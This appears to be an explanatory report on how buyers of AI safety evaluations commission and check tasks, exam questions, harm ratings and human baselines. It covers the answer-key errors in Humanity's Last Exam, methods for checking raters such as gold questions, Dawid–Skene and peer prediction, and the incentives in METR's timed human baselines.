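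Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000 and, in rare cases, $20,000. At METR's base rate, $200 to $2,000 would buy a task 40 minutes to just under seven hours long. Task builders can also work by the hour. In August 2026 the recruitment company Mercor offered $70–100 an hour to people who could design graduate-level science problems for a benchmark. AISI's rate was higher, but contributors earned it only if their task succeeded. Someone with a 50% chance of success would expect to earn an average of £50–100 an hour.

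None of these figures tracks the price of similar tasks over time, so they can't show how much the new demand has raised prices. They do show that secrecy is expensive, since two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A safety tester needs something close to exclusivity, because a task that the supplier also sells for training is no longer a fair test of the models trained on it.

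Laboratories also have a reason to pay more for quality. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that a poor task wastes the computing used to train on it, which the company estimates at about $2,400 per task. If 15% of cheap tasks are useless, the expected waste is $360 per task, so a buyer should be willing to pay up to that much extra to avoid it. Mechanize sells environments and gains if buyers accept this, but the reasoning holds wherever computing costs more than the task. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is the hard part. Competition for task reviewers may therefore affect safety organisations more than competition for task writers.

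Tasks made for training may not suit a safety test. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so several interviewees wanted tasks that the model completes at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. But a test meant to warn of future abilities needs some tasks that no current model can do.

Such tasks are becoming very long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even its expanded task suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already solve most of it. At $300 an hour, a task that takes a professional three 40-hour weeks would cost $36,000, and one full quality-assurance run would take a tester three weeks. For coding tasks of this length, METR funded and helped develop a joint project with Epoch AI instead of asking individual contributors to submit them (Rein (2026), in *MirrorCode*).

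## Commissioning exam questions that AI models fail

An exam question usually takes less time to write than a test task for an agent, and software can mark the answers, so a buyer can commission thousands of questions from strangers. The answer key is the weak point, because a model is marked wrong when the key is wrong, just as it is when the question is too hard.

### The prizes in Humanity's Last Exam

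The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI collected the questions for Humanity's Last Exam in autumn 2024. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, for a combined total of $500,000. Scale AI advertised that anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of whom were academics or had graduate degrees.

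The money alone was poor pay for most question writers. About 13,000 questions reached human review, and each had roughly a 4% chance of a prize. They earned $38 each on average, but half the money went to just 50 of them. A writer who spent three hours on each reviewed question would have averaged about $13 an hour, not counting time spent on questions that didn't reach review.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organisers' paper in *Nature*, describes the rules. Each question needed one short, unambiguous answer that a web search would not turn up. Writers also had to submit a written solution and give their name and affiliation. The organisers banned open-ended questions and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

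Before submitting a question, the writer had to test it on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A free-form question qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question qualified if at most one model got it right, because a model can guess the correct option. If six models guess at random among five options, a question has a 66% chance of qualifying under this rule, compared with 26% if every model had to fail.

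Writers made more than 70,000 attempts at a question the models would fail, and 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers and organisers narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, and then to a public set and a private one. According to Scale Labs, the public set shrank from 2,700 questions to 2,500 when the organisers acted on outside feedback and removed questions that a search could answer.

Whether a question passed the filter depended partly on chance, because a model's answers vary between runs. When the organisers later ran the same models on the finished exam, GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and o1 answered 8.0%.

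### Why the filter concentrates mistakes

Models almost always fail a question whose answer key is wrong. A model that works out the right answer is marked wrong, and one that makes a mistake will rarely make the same one as the question's writer. Models fail a sound question only if it is hard. Selecting questions that models fail therefore keeps nearly all the faulty questions and discards most of the good ones.

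Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, and all of these passed. That makes 3,500 faulty questions among the 13,000 that reached human review, or 27%. The general formula is

share wrong after filtering = (share wrong before × chance that a wrong one passes) ÷ overall pass rate.

Here it gives 0.05 × 1 ÷ 0.186 = 0.27. Only the pass rate of 18.6% comes from the organisers' figures. The 5% is an assumption, and so is treating every attempt as a separate question. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

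| Assumption | Share of passing questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|
| 5% of attempts have a wrong key, and all of them pass | 27% |
| The same, but a fifth of the wrong keys match a mistake that models also make | 22% |
| Writers tried each question twice on average, so there were 35,000 questions, 5% of them wrong | 13% |
| As in the first row, but stronger models solve two thirds of the sound questions that had passed | 52% |

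The last row matters most to anyone commissioning questions now. Better models answer more of the sound questions correctly, so those questions drop out of the pool while the faulty ones stay. A buyer who repeats the exercise with a newer model therefore needs better checking to keep the same error rate. This happens even when nobody cheats and careful writers are wrong only one time in twenty.

### What the reviewers checked

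Human review could have corrected this. Scale AI recruited reviewers with graduate degrees through Outlier, its platform for paid experts. In the first round, one to three of them scored each question against a standard rubric and suggested improvements. In the second, organisers and trained reviewers approved the best questions for the exam.

Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* did not have to check a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They mainly judged whether a question followed the guidelines. In five minutes, a reviewer can notice that a question is vague or has two possible answers, but can rarely find a wrong step in a graduate-level proof. The questions that take longest to check are often the ones the organizers most wanted.

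The rule saved a lot of money. If an expert needs two hours to solve a question and charges $100 an hour, solving all 13,000 would have cost $2.6 million, about five times the prize pool. Solving only the final 2,500 would have cost $500,000, the same as the prizes. The organisers could have bought an independent solution to every public question by adding $500,000 to their budget, or by offering fewer or smaller prizes.

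### Looking for errors afterwards

Before release, the organisers recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. Organisers, writers and auditors then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. Errors tended to occur in open-ended questions, questions that depended on rounded numbers, and questions from writers whose submissions had often been rejected. The organisers removed or revised similar questions and audited a new sample of 200. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement in the public set at 15.4%. A sample of 200 gives that estimate a margin of error of about five percentage points.

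The month after announcing the exam, the organisers opened a bounty for errors, which closed on 21 March 2025. It paid for major errors in questions and answers but not for typing mistakes, and only the first person to report an error could earn a reward. Scale AI's terms guaranteed no reward for any report, "regardless of severity or impact", allowed the organisers to reduce or revoke rewards without notice, and disqualified anyone who posted an error publicly. The organisers promised a public list of reported errors, which would let people see what others had already found. Still, because the reward was uncertain, people had more reason to look for obvious mistakes than to work through long solutions to graduate-level questions.

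Many disputed answers remained after the bounty. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later used human experts and its own software to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) had answers that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted. It then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

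One of the disputed questions asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson, that it is probably a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it. A chemist could therefore defend a different answer. FutureHouse thought the incentive to write questions that models fail had encouraged trick questions. That is plausible, but FutureHouse did not compare these questions with ones that similar experts had written without a difficulty filter.

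The organisers responded with a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question. They argued for several reviewers, because sometimes only one knew of the decades-old paper that confirmed an answer. They also said some outside reviewers had misunderstood multiple-choice questions that asked for the most plausible option, and had looked for a source that proved the answer.

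Counting every reviewer's objection exaggerates the exam's error rate. If three reviewers work independently and each wrongly disputes 5% of good questions, together they will dispute about 14% of them. But discussing objections with the question's writer can make the error rate look too low. The writer usually knows the subject best and wants to keep the question in the exam, so a reviewer who is right may still give way.

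The organisers' remaining defence is that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders find hard to confirm from published work. This defence is weaker, because the same paper describes every answer as easy to verify. If only the writer can confirm an answer, the buyer has to take the writer's word for it and cannot tell a wrong answer key from expert knowledge.

### Repairing the whole exam

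In February 2026, a team from the Chinese technology company Alibaba published *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a check of all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and solution. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared the results with the answer key. Alibaba's own experts then accepted a question only if they saw no problem in the question or the answer and no serious ambiguity.

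Only 668 questions (27%) passed in their original form. Where a fault looked repairable, two expert teams separately proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined them without changing what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 repaired questions (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) stayed in an "uncertain" group, each with a note on why it was in doubt and what kind of expert might settle it.

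The 73% figure includes exam questions whose original answers may be correct. A repair might add a missing assumption without changing the answer. An uncertain question may be good, because Zhai and colleagues classed questions as uncertain when they lacked the right expertise or when experts continued to disagree. They also repaired only questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a faulty history question could not join the repaired group however easy it was to fix.

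| Check | Questions covered | What counted against a question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' second audit | A sample of 200 from the exam | An expert's objection, after discussion with the writer | 15.4% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research directly contradicted the answer | 29% |
| Organisers' later review | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement among several reviewers | About 18% |
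| The same review, counted differently | Biology, chemistry and health | Any one reviewer disagreed | 25% |
| HLE-Verified | All 2,500 | A fault that experts could repair | 46% |
| HLE-Verified | All 2,500 | Doubt that the checkers could not settle | 28% |

These percentages measure different things in different groups of questions, so their average would be meaningless. The gap between 18% and 25% is the most informative, because both figures come from the same review and differ only in how many people must object. FutureHouse's 29% is fairly close to 25%, which suggests much of its dispute with the organisers is about who decides that an answer is wrong.

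The models' scores provide another rough estimate of the share of faulty questions. Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the original and corrected exams, and accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. On questions where the original statement or answer was wrong, it rose by 30 to 40 points. If these questions produced the whole gain, and both scores covered the same questions, they would make up 18% to 33% of the total. This agrees with the other checks, but the evidence is not fully independent. AI models helped find the faults and suggest corrections, so the new answer keys may favour answers that models tend to give. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, which compete on exams like this one.

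Errors of this size matter more as models improve. Suppose 15% of the keys are wrong and no model matches a wrong key. GPT-5 scored 25% on the original exam, so wrong keys would account for only a fifth of its failures. A model that could answer 90% of the sound questions would score 76.5%, and wrong keys would account for almost two thirds of its failures, so someone studying them to learn what the model can't do would mostly find mistakes in the exam. A score above 85% would be suspicious, because the model would have to reproduce some of the writers' errors, perhaps after seeing the answers in training.

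### Paying writers when experts agree with them

Writers of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, instead earned bonuses when other experts in the subject answered correctly and when skilled people from other fields did not. A wrong answer key then costs the writer money, because experts who solve the question properly will disagree with it.

How well this works depends on how the buyer combines the two conditions. In the invented example below, two experts and three skilled non-experts attempt each question separately. Experts match the answer key on 75% of sound hard questions, 95% of easy ones and 10% of those with a wrong key. For non-experts, the figures are 35%, 80% and 10%.

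| Bonus to the writer | Sound and hard | Sound and easy | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 per expert who matches the key, $10 per non-expert who doesn't | $50 | $44 | $31 |
| $5 per expert who matches, $20 per non-expert who doesn't | $47 | $22 | $55 |
| $120 only if both experts match and at least two non-experts don't | $48 | $11 | $1 |

The first scheme pays almost as much for easy questions as for hard ones. The second has the same fault as the difficulty filter, because the easiest way to make non-experts fail is to have a wrong answer key. Paying the bonus only when both conditions are met works best, since a question with a wrong key fails one condition and an easy question fails the other. However, a writer with a sound, hard question still has a 60% chance of earning no bonus, so the buyer should also pay a fixed fee for each serious submission.

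The expert condition is demanding. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* reports that experts answered 65% of GPQA's questions correctly and non-experts 34%. Expert agreement rises to 74% if we allow for slips caused by the questions' difficulty. A writer can therefore lose a bonus because of an expert's mistake, and has some reason to choose a slightly easier question that experts will get right.

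Agreement can also be misleading. If a textbook error is widespread, the writer and both experts may all repeat it, and everyone will be paid for a wrong answer. Experts can match the answer key by guessing, too. On a multiple-choice question with four options, two experts who are guessing will both match it about 6% of the time. Asking them to explain their answers would expose most guesses, but not a shared misconception.

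The gap between experts and non-experts also doesn't show what a question measures. Chemists may do better than physicists on a question about an obscure compound only because they have met the compound before. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* disputes the common description of GPQA as a test of reasoning, since its questions largely reward finding information that is hard to search for. Either ability may be worth measuring in a safety test, but the buyer should decide which one it wants before setting the bonus.

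### The order of checks

A buyer can't afford to have experts solve every submission, but it can use cheap checks to choose which ones experts solve. In the order below, experts solve questions after the difficulty filter, because mistakes are concentrated among the questions that pass it, and before the buyer makes any large payment.

1. Software rejects duplicates, submissions without a solution, and answers in a form that it can't mark.
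2. Several current models attempt each question a number of times. The buyer removes questions that they answer reliably, and marks those on which different models agree on an answer that isn't in the key. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the question or key, so a confident "failure" deserves early attention.
3. Models with web search attempt the questions that remain. If search turns a failure into a success, a person checks whether the answer was easy to find. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam used this test to remove searchable questions.
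4. An expert whom the buyer chose, and pays by the hour, solves each remaining question without seeing the key or the writer's solution.
5. If the expert's answer differs from the key, a second expert also solves the question without seeing the key. The buyer can accept the question if this answer matches. Otherwise, someone with no stake in the result reads both sides' reasoning and decides.
6. The buyer pays the prizes, then keeps a private portion of the questions and continues to pay for reports of errors in the public portion.

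Humanity's Last Exam did part of the last step well. It has a private set of questions for detecting models that have learned the public answers, and thousands of late submissions supplied a second private set. The organisers also planned HLE-Rolling, a version they would update with corrections and new questions. But a buyer who finds most errors after release has already paid for the faulty questions, and other people may have published scores that depend on them.

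Expert checking is expensive. Suppose that 27% of 1,000 questions that the models failed have wrong answer keys, and that an expert's answer matches the key on 75% of the sound questions and 5% of the faulty ones. The first expert accepts 561 questions, of which 2.4% are faulty. Sending the other 439 to a second expert recovers 137 sound questions and lets in about 13 more faulty ones. This leaves about 711 accepted questions, 3.7% of them faulty, without a final judgement on the questions where neither expert matched the key. If each attempt takes two hours at $100 an hour, the checking costs about $405 per accepted question.

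The prizes in Humanity's Last Exam averaged $200 per public question. Spending another $405 per question on checking would reduce the number of questions $500,000 could buy from 2,500 to about 830. For a model that scores around 50%, the margin of sampling error would grow from about 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points. But wrong answers in the key for 15% of the questions can lower a strong model's score by more than 13 points, so the smaller, checked exam is the better purchase for most buyers.

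## Checking ratings and measurements that cannot be rerun

Buyers cannot check a harm rating, an expert's judgement of dangerous detail or a timed human baseline by working through it again, as they could with a disputed exam answer. They have to look for patterns across many items and people instead.

### Gold questions

A gold question is an item whose answer the buyer already knows, mixed into the ordinary work. Suppose raters label replies as harmful or safe, and the buyer includes ten gold questions and requires at least eight correct answers. Someone who clicks at random has about a 5% chance of passing, and a careful rater who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. But someone who takes care over half the items and clicks at random on the rest still has a 38% chance, so a short test is much worse at catching raters who are careless on some items than those who click at random throughout.

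Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that gold questions should look like ordinary items and have nearly certain answers. If reasonable people split 60 to 40 on an item, a careful rater matches the buyer's answer 60% of the time and a random clicker 50%. The buyer would need about 270 such items to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction. If careful raters matched 95% of the time, about ten items would be enough. In the paper's trials on Prolific, a site for recruiting paid participants, well-chosen gold questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the hidden instructions that surveys often use to test attention.

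Raters can learn to spot gold questions because each one has to be shown to many raters. Suppose 1,000 raters each see five gold questions from a pool of 50, while three raters see each ordinary item. Each gold question then reaches 100 raters. If 100 raters compare notes, about ten of them will have seen any given gold question, and any item that more than three have seen must be gold.

Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser plug-in that pools workers' observations in this way (*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*). In their experiment, workers spent more time on the items it flagged but did not neglect the others, so overall quality rose. A rater who wanted to save time could still use the flags to skip everything else. Buyers can retire gold questions after a few uses, or have an expert check a random sample of finished work, which involves no test questions for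 workers to identify.

Gold questions are also poor at catching people who copy answers from a chatbot, because a chatbot usually answers correctly when the right answer is nearly certain.

### Asking several people

A buyer can instead ask several people to rate each item and take the majority answer. If three independent raters are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right on 89.6% of items (all three are right on 51.2% and exactly two on 38.4%). Using five raters raises this to 94.2% and costs two thirds more.

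The gain depends on raters making different mistakes. If all three paste the item into the same AI model, which is right 80% of the time, the majority is also right 80% of the time. Two copiers out of three are enough to remove the whole gain, because they always form the majority. If two of five raters copy, accuracy falls to 89.6%, the same as with three independent raters. The buyer may not notice, because copying makes raters agree more often, which makes the data look better.

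### Estimating each rater's error rate

A majority vote gives careless raters as much weight as careful ones. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates the true labels and each rater's reliability together, without an answer key. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal label 100 replies, about half of them harmful. All three agree on 45, Ana is outvoted on 13, and Ben and Cal are each outvoted on 21.

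1. Guess the true labels by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rate from those guesses. This gives 13% for Ana and 21% each for Ben and Cal.
3. Use the error rates to re-estimate the labels. Where Ana disagrees, either she is wrong and the others are right (0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.081), or she is right and both others are wrong (0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.038). The majority therefore has a 0.081 ÷ (0.081 + 0.038) = 68% chance of being right.
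4. Re-estimate the error rates, weighting each possible label by its probability, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

| Who disagreed | Replies | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 | 99% | 98% |
| Ana | 13 | 68% | 38% |
| Ben | 21 | 87% | 90% |
| Cal | 21 | 87% | 90% |

From the seventh round on, the method uses Ana's label even when both other raters disagree with her. The final estimated error rates are 10% for Ana and 30% for each of the others. The expected number of correct labels rises from 87 to 90, a modest gain, but the buyer also learns whom to rehire. This example assumes that raters are as likely to miss harm as to see it where there is none. The full method estimates these two error rates separately.

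Copying can make the method rank less accurate raters above more accurate ones. Suppose Ben and Cal use the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time, while Ana works alone and is right 90% of the time. Ben and Cal always agree, and Ana disagrees with them on about 34% of replies. The method then estimates an error rate of 0% for Ben and Cal and about 34% for Ana.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, tested this weakness by replacing some raters in real datasets with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random and others mostly gave the most common label. On preference labels, where people choose the better of two replies, Dawid–Skene had an average 68% chance of ranking a genuine rater above a cheat, compared with 50% for guessing. In the worst tenth of trials, the figure was 41% or less, so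 the method was more likely to rank the cheat higher. It did better on labels for toxic comments, at 85%.

### Paying by comparison with other raters

Some economists have proposed paying raters according to how their reports compare with other people's. The simplest version pays whenever two raters agree, but this can pay raters less for honestly reporting rare harms. Suppose 10% of replies are harmful and each rater judges 80% of replies correctly. A rater who thinks a reply is harmful has only a 38% chance of matching a colleague by saying so, but a 62% chance by calling it safe.

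*Peer prediction* corrects for this by treating each report as a forecast of what a colleague will say. In this example, "harmful" counts as a forecast that the colleague has a 38% chance of saying "harmful", and "safe" counts as a forecast of 22%. The buyer then pays by a scoring rule under which accurate forecasts earn the most on average. With a common rule that pays up to $1, a rater who sees harm expects 76 cents for reporting it and 73 cents for hiding it. The buyer may have to multiply the payments to make that difference worth any effort.

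*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that peer prediction assumes raters start with the same beliefs and then each receive an imperfect signal of the truth. In the example, all raters must start out believing that 10% of replies are harmful, and the buyer must know that they believe this. These are strong assumptions for a new kind of harm.

Honesty is also only one possible equilibrium, a situation where nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. Each rater earns 95 cents if everyone says "safe" without reading, but an average of 81 cents if everyone is honest. Many early designs had this fault, according to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016).

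Later designs score two raters by how often they agree on the same item, minus how often they agree on different items. Honest raters in the example match on 68% of shared items and 61.5% of unrelated ones, for a score of 6.5 points. If everyone always says "safe", both figures are 100% and the score is zero. But people who copy the same chatbot match on every shared item. If the chatbot is as accurate as a rater, they score 38.5 points, about six times as much as honest raters.

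As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues have the buyer label the items with its own AI model and compare raters only across items that the model labeled the same way. Raters who copy that model's labels exactly then earn nothing. The method ranked genuine raters above cheats 85% of the time on preference labels, and 77% or less in the worst tenth of trials. However, the buyer in this test used the same model as the cheats. The method works less well when the two models differ, and people who do the work and then blend their answers with a chatbot's can still beat it.

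Under *Bayesian truth serum*, devised by Drazen Prelec, raters give their own answer and forecast how everyone else will answer. They earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than people forecast. If 30% of raters say "harmful" and the average forecast was 20%, that answer earns a bonus despite being in the minority. People who hold a view tend to give higher forecasts for it than other people do, so their honest answer is the one most likely to be more common than forecast. Raters can be paid separately for the accuracy of their forecasts. The method also requires shared starting beliefs and works best with many raters, so it is a poor fit for a panel of three biologists.

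There is little evidence that peer-prediction payments improve real work. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites a laboratory experiment in which people told the truth more often under fixed pay than under peer-prediction payments. Peer-prediction scores are safer for choosing whose work to check than for setting pay.

### How often to audit

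Suppose a batch of ratings pays $50 and doing it properly takes effort that the rater values at $30. Someone who skips the work saves $30, but loses the $50 and any future earnings if an audit catches them. Honest work therefore pays when

audit chance × (wage + future earnings lost) ≥ cost of effort.

If the rater has no future work to lose, the buyer has to audit at least 30 ÷ 50 = 60% of batches. If the rater would also lose $250 of future work, 30 ÷ 300 = 10% is enough. If an expert charges $100 to check a batch, the average cost of auditing falls from $60 per batch to $10. Offering raters regular work therefore helps to control quality, provided that a dismissed rater can't return under another name.

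The rule assumes that audits are never wrong. If an audit catches 80% of careless batches but also fails 10% of careful ones, working carefully reduces the chance of failing an audit by only 70 percentage points, and the necessary audit rate rises from 10% to about 14%. AI makes careless work harder to recognise. If audits caught only half of careless batches, and never failed careful ones, the necessary rate would be 20%.

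Checking more answers in each batch helps less than one would expect from ordinary statistics, because raters can adjust their effort to the test. In Liu and colleagues' model, the buyer's loss from not seeing effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of answers checked. Checking 100 answers would still leave about 42% of the loss that remains when checking 25.

### Fining errors and rewarding those who find them

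Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, hired 16 students to verify descriptions of AI experiments that software had extracted from research papers. Each annotation earned $5, but if another annotator found it to be wrong, the original annotator lost $3 to the finder. In each of four rounds, new annotators checked a random sample of 400 examples. The share they found to be mislabeled fell from 11% to 2.5%.

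There was no control group, so it isn't clear how much of the fall in the error rate was due to the fines and rewards. The finished set had 1,585 examples, so each round covered about a quarter of it. If checkers corrected every error in each sample and nothing else changed, the error rate would have fallen to about 4.6% by the fourth round. The payments may explain the rest of the fall, but so might practice or less thorough checking. A checker could expect to earn 33 cents per example from rewards when 11% were wrong, but only 7.5 cents when 2.5% were, so checkers had less reason to look hard as errors became rarer.

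The students could also settle arguments by checking the original paper. People who rate harm have no such reference, so the same scheme could punish someone for an unusual but reasonable opinion. A buyer who copies it should fine raters only for clear breaches of the instructions and have a third person confirm each breach.

### Undisclosed use of AI

Evidence on how many paid participants secretly use AI comes mostly from surveys and writing tasks. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes an analysis of keystrokes from 928 people on Prolific between May and July 2025. Despite measures to deter cheating, about 9% submitted text they had apparently not typed themselves. This group scored up to 1.5 standard deviations better than other participants, so a buyer who looks only for bad work would miss them. But their questionnaire answers were less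 consistent, and they were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant.

*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) similarly found a significant increase in AI-generated answers when it compared seven survey studies from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Software that takes part by itself is a separate problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found very little sign of AI agents on most platforms. The exception was Amazon Mechanical Turk, where 16% of responses were apparently automated, though probably by older kinds of bot.

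None of these figures measures how common copying is among people who rate harm. Someone who clicks "safe" leaves almost no keystrokes to analyse, and choosing a label with a chatbot takes even less effort than writing with one. A planned trial on the AEA RCT Registry (2026) would vary base pay and bonuses among about 3,000 people whose tasks include data labelling, which could show whether better pay reduces AI use.

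Banning AI can make the work worse. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), an early study of workers who wrote summaries, those asked not to use AI left out more essential information. A buyer who wants facts may prefer to allow AI and ask people to disclose it. But copying from a chatbot defeats the purpose of collecting opinions about harm, because the buyer could have asked the chatbot directly. Copying can also distort whose views are counted. Stanford GSB reported that Prolific participants who were newer to the site, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to say they had used AI to write answers.

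### Error and honest disagreement about harm

If three raters call a reply harmful and two call it safe, the two may have made a mistake, or sensible people may simply disagree about the reply. A joke about a religion, for example, may offend some raters and seem harmless to others. Taking the majority label hides whether the split came from error or disagreement.

Liu and colleagues model the chance that a rater chooses reply 1 over reply 2 as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ measure how good the replies are and θ runs from 0 for a rater who clicks at random to 1 for a fully careful one. If the replies differ by 0.4, a careful rater picks the better one 60% of the time and a half-careful rater (θ = 0.5) 55%. If they differ by 3, the figures are 95% and 82%. Frequent mistakes on clear items therefore suggest carelessness, but disagreement on close ones is weak evidence about effort.

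A buyer can use AI models to help find the close items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 crowd workers label texts on which AI models had agreed most or least. The workers disagreed more on the texts the models had disagreed on, which suggests that those texts are ambiguous. But on both easy and hard tasks, the workers agreed less with the study's other human coders than the models did, so some of the workers' disagreement was probably error. These results also raise a doubt about Zhang and colleagues' remedy, which relies on people agreeing with each other in ways that AI models don't reproduce.

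Where raters genuinely disagree, the buyer should keep all the ratings and report the split. The buyer can also show raters the same item again a few weeks later. Someone with a settled opinion will usually give the same rating, while a careless rater often won't. If raters from one country or profession consistently differ from the rest, the buyer shouldn't correct the difference as an error, because it is information about who would find the output harmful.

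Judging dangerous detail requires experts, and five expert judgements per item would be too expensive. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used a cheaper design to check exam questions for flaws. One researcher labelled every item, and another labelled a sample of 50 for each type of judgement. The two agreed more than 80% of the time.

Raw agreement can mislead when dangerous answers are rare. If two experts each flag 5% of answers at random, they agree on 90.5% of answers by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Two experts who each flag 5% and agree on 95% of answers have a kappa of (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.47, so their agreement is much weaker than the 95% suggests. The buyer should then have them discuss the answers that only one of them flagged, since missing a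 real danger may do more harm than a false alarm.

### Timing people for human baselines

METR measures AI agents by the length of task they can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain how METR collected these human baselines in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. For its HCAST tasks, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, had them work in the same computer environment as the agents, and recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. It excluded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. About 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes, and METR set each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times.

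METR selected people with a paid sample task instead of requiring formal qualifications. Besides hourly pay, they could earn two bonuses based on the average time people took to finish the task. They got $50 per average hour for succeeding and another $100 per average hour for finishing fastest. For a task that takes eight hours on average, the bonuses are $400 and $800.

Each part of this scheme can affect the measured time. Hourly pay encourages people to work slowly, especially if they expect someone else to win the speed bonus. The speed bonus encourages them to rush and to drop tasks that are going badly. For example, someone stuck on the eight-hour task might have a 30% chance of finishing in four more hours, too late to be fastest. Continuing would be worth $30 an hour in expected bonuses, while switching to a one-hour task with a 90% chance of success and a 40% chance of being fastest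 would be worth $85.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the pay encouraged people to guess or give up early, and that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter. Suppose five people would need 3, 5, 8, 14 and 20 hours, but everyone stops after eight. The geometric mean of the three successful times is 4.9 hours, but the geometric mean of all five would have been 8.0. This bias is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. METR's human testers had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours when measured by the method it uses for AI, even though it paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think the incentives made this figure artificially low.

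People take longer when the work is unfamiliar. On a few real problems from METR's software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Contractors' times may still be the right comparison for an AI agent that is also new to the software, but they overstate how long an experienced employee would need. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit.

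The evidence is most limited for long tasks. METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

People willing to work without AI are also becoming harder to find. In a separate experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers, METR (2026) paid 57 developers to do some of their own tasks with AI and others without. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour in an earlier study to $50, which probably made this worse. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helped most, so the experiment likely understated AI's benefit.

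New human baselines face a similar problem, because people who still agree to work without AI may not be typical. Engineers may also have lost practice. *cyborg evals* gives a hypothetical example of a task that took eight hours in 2024 and now takes 20 without AI. If engineers have slowed down in this way, combining new human times with old ones would make AI appear to improve faster than it has.

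METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. A buyer could also pay the full hourly rate for an agreed period whether or not the person succeeds, with a modest success bonus that doesn't depend on beating anyone. It should record an unfinished attempt as "more than eight hours" instead of discarding it. In the example with five people, the buyer can then calculate the median time, which is eight hours, even though two of them never finished.

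## Using credit as part of the reward

Some contributors, such as a student who finds a flaw or an engineer who hopes to move into AI safety, may care more about having something to show an employer than about money. Credit costs the buyer very little, so it is easy to hand out carelessly. Its value depends on what someone who doesn't know the contributor can learn from it.

### What each form of credit proves

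| Form of credit | What it proves to a third party | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | The organisers accepted a contribution | How much the person did, and how well |
| Named acknowledgement | The buyer used something the person supplied | What it was |
| Vulnerability record | Someone gave a reported flaw a public number | Whether the flaw is real and who found it |
| Leaderboard rank | The person outscored others under the contest's rules | Whether skill, speed or repetition earned the points |
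| Certificate | The person took part or passed a set test | How demanding the test was |
| Route to a job | The buyer was impressed enough to consider hiring | Other employers see nothing |

Besides its bounty and the chance of faster hiring, METR offered an acknowledgement in its task suite's introductory file to anyone whose task or specification it used. Contributors could therefore earn credit for a good specification without building the task.

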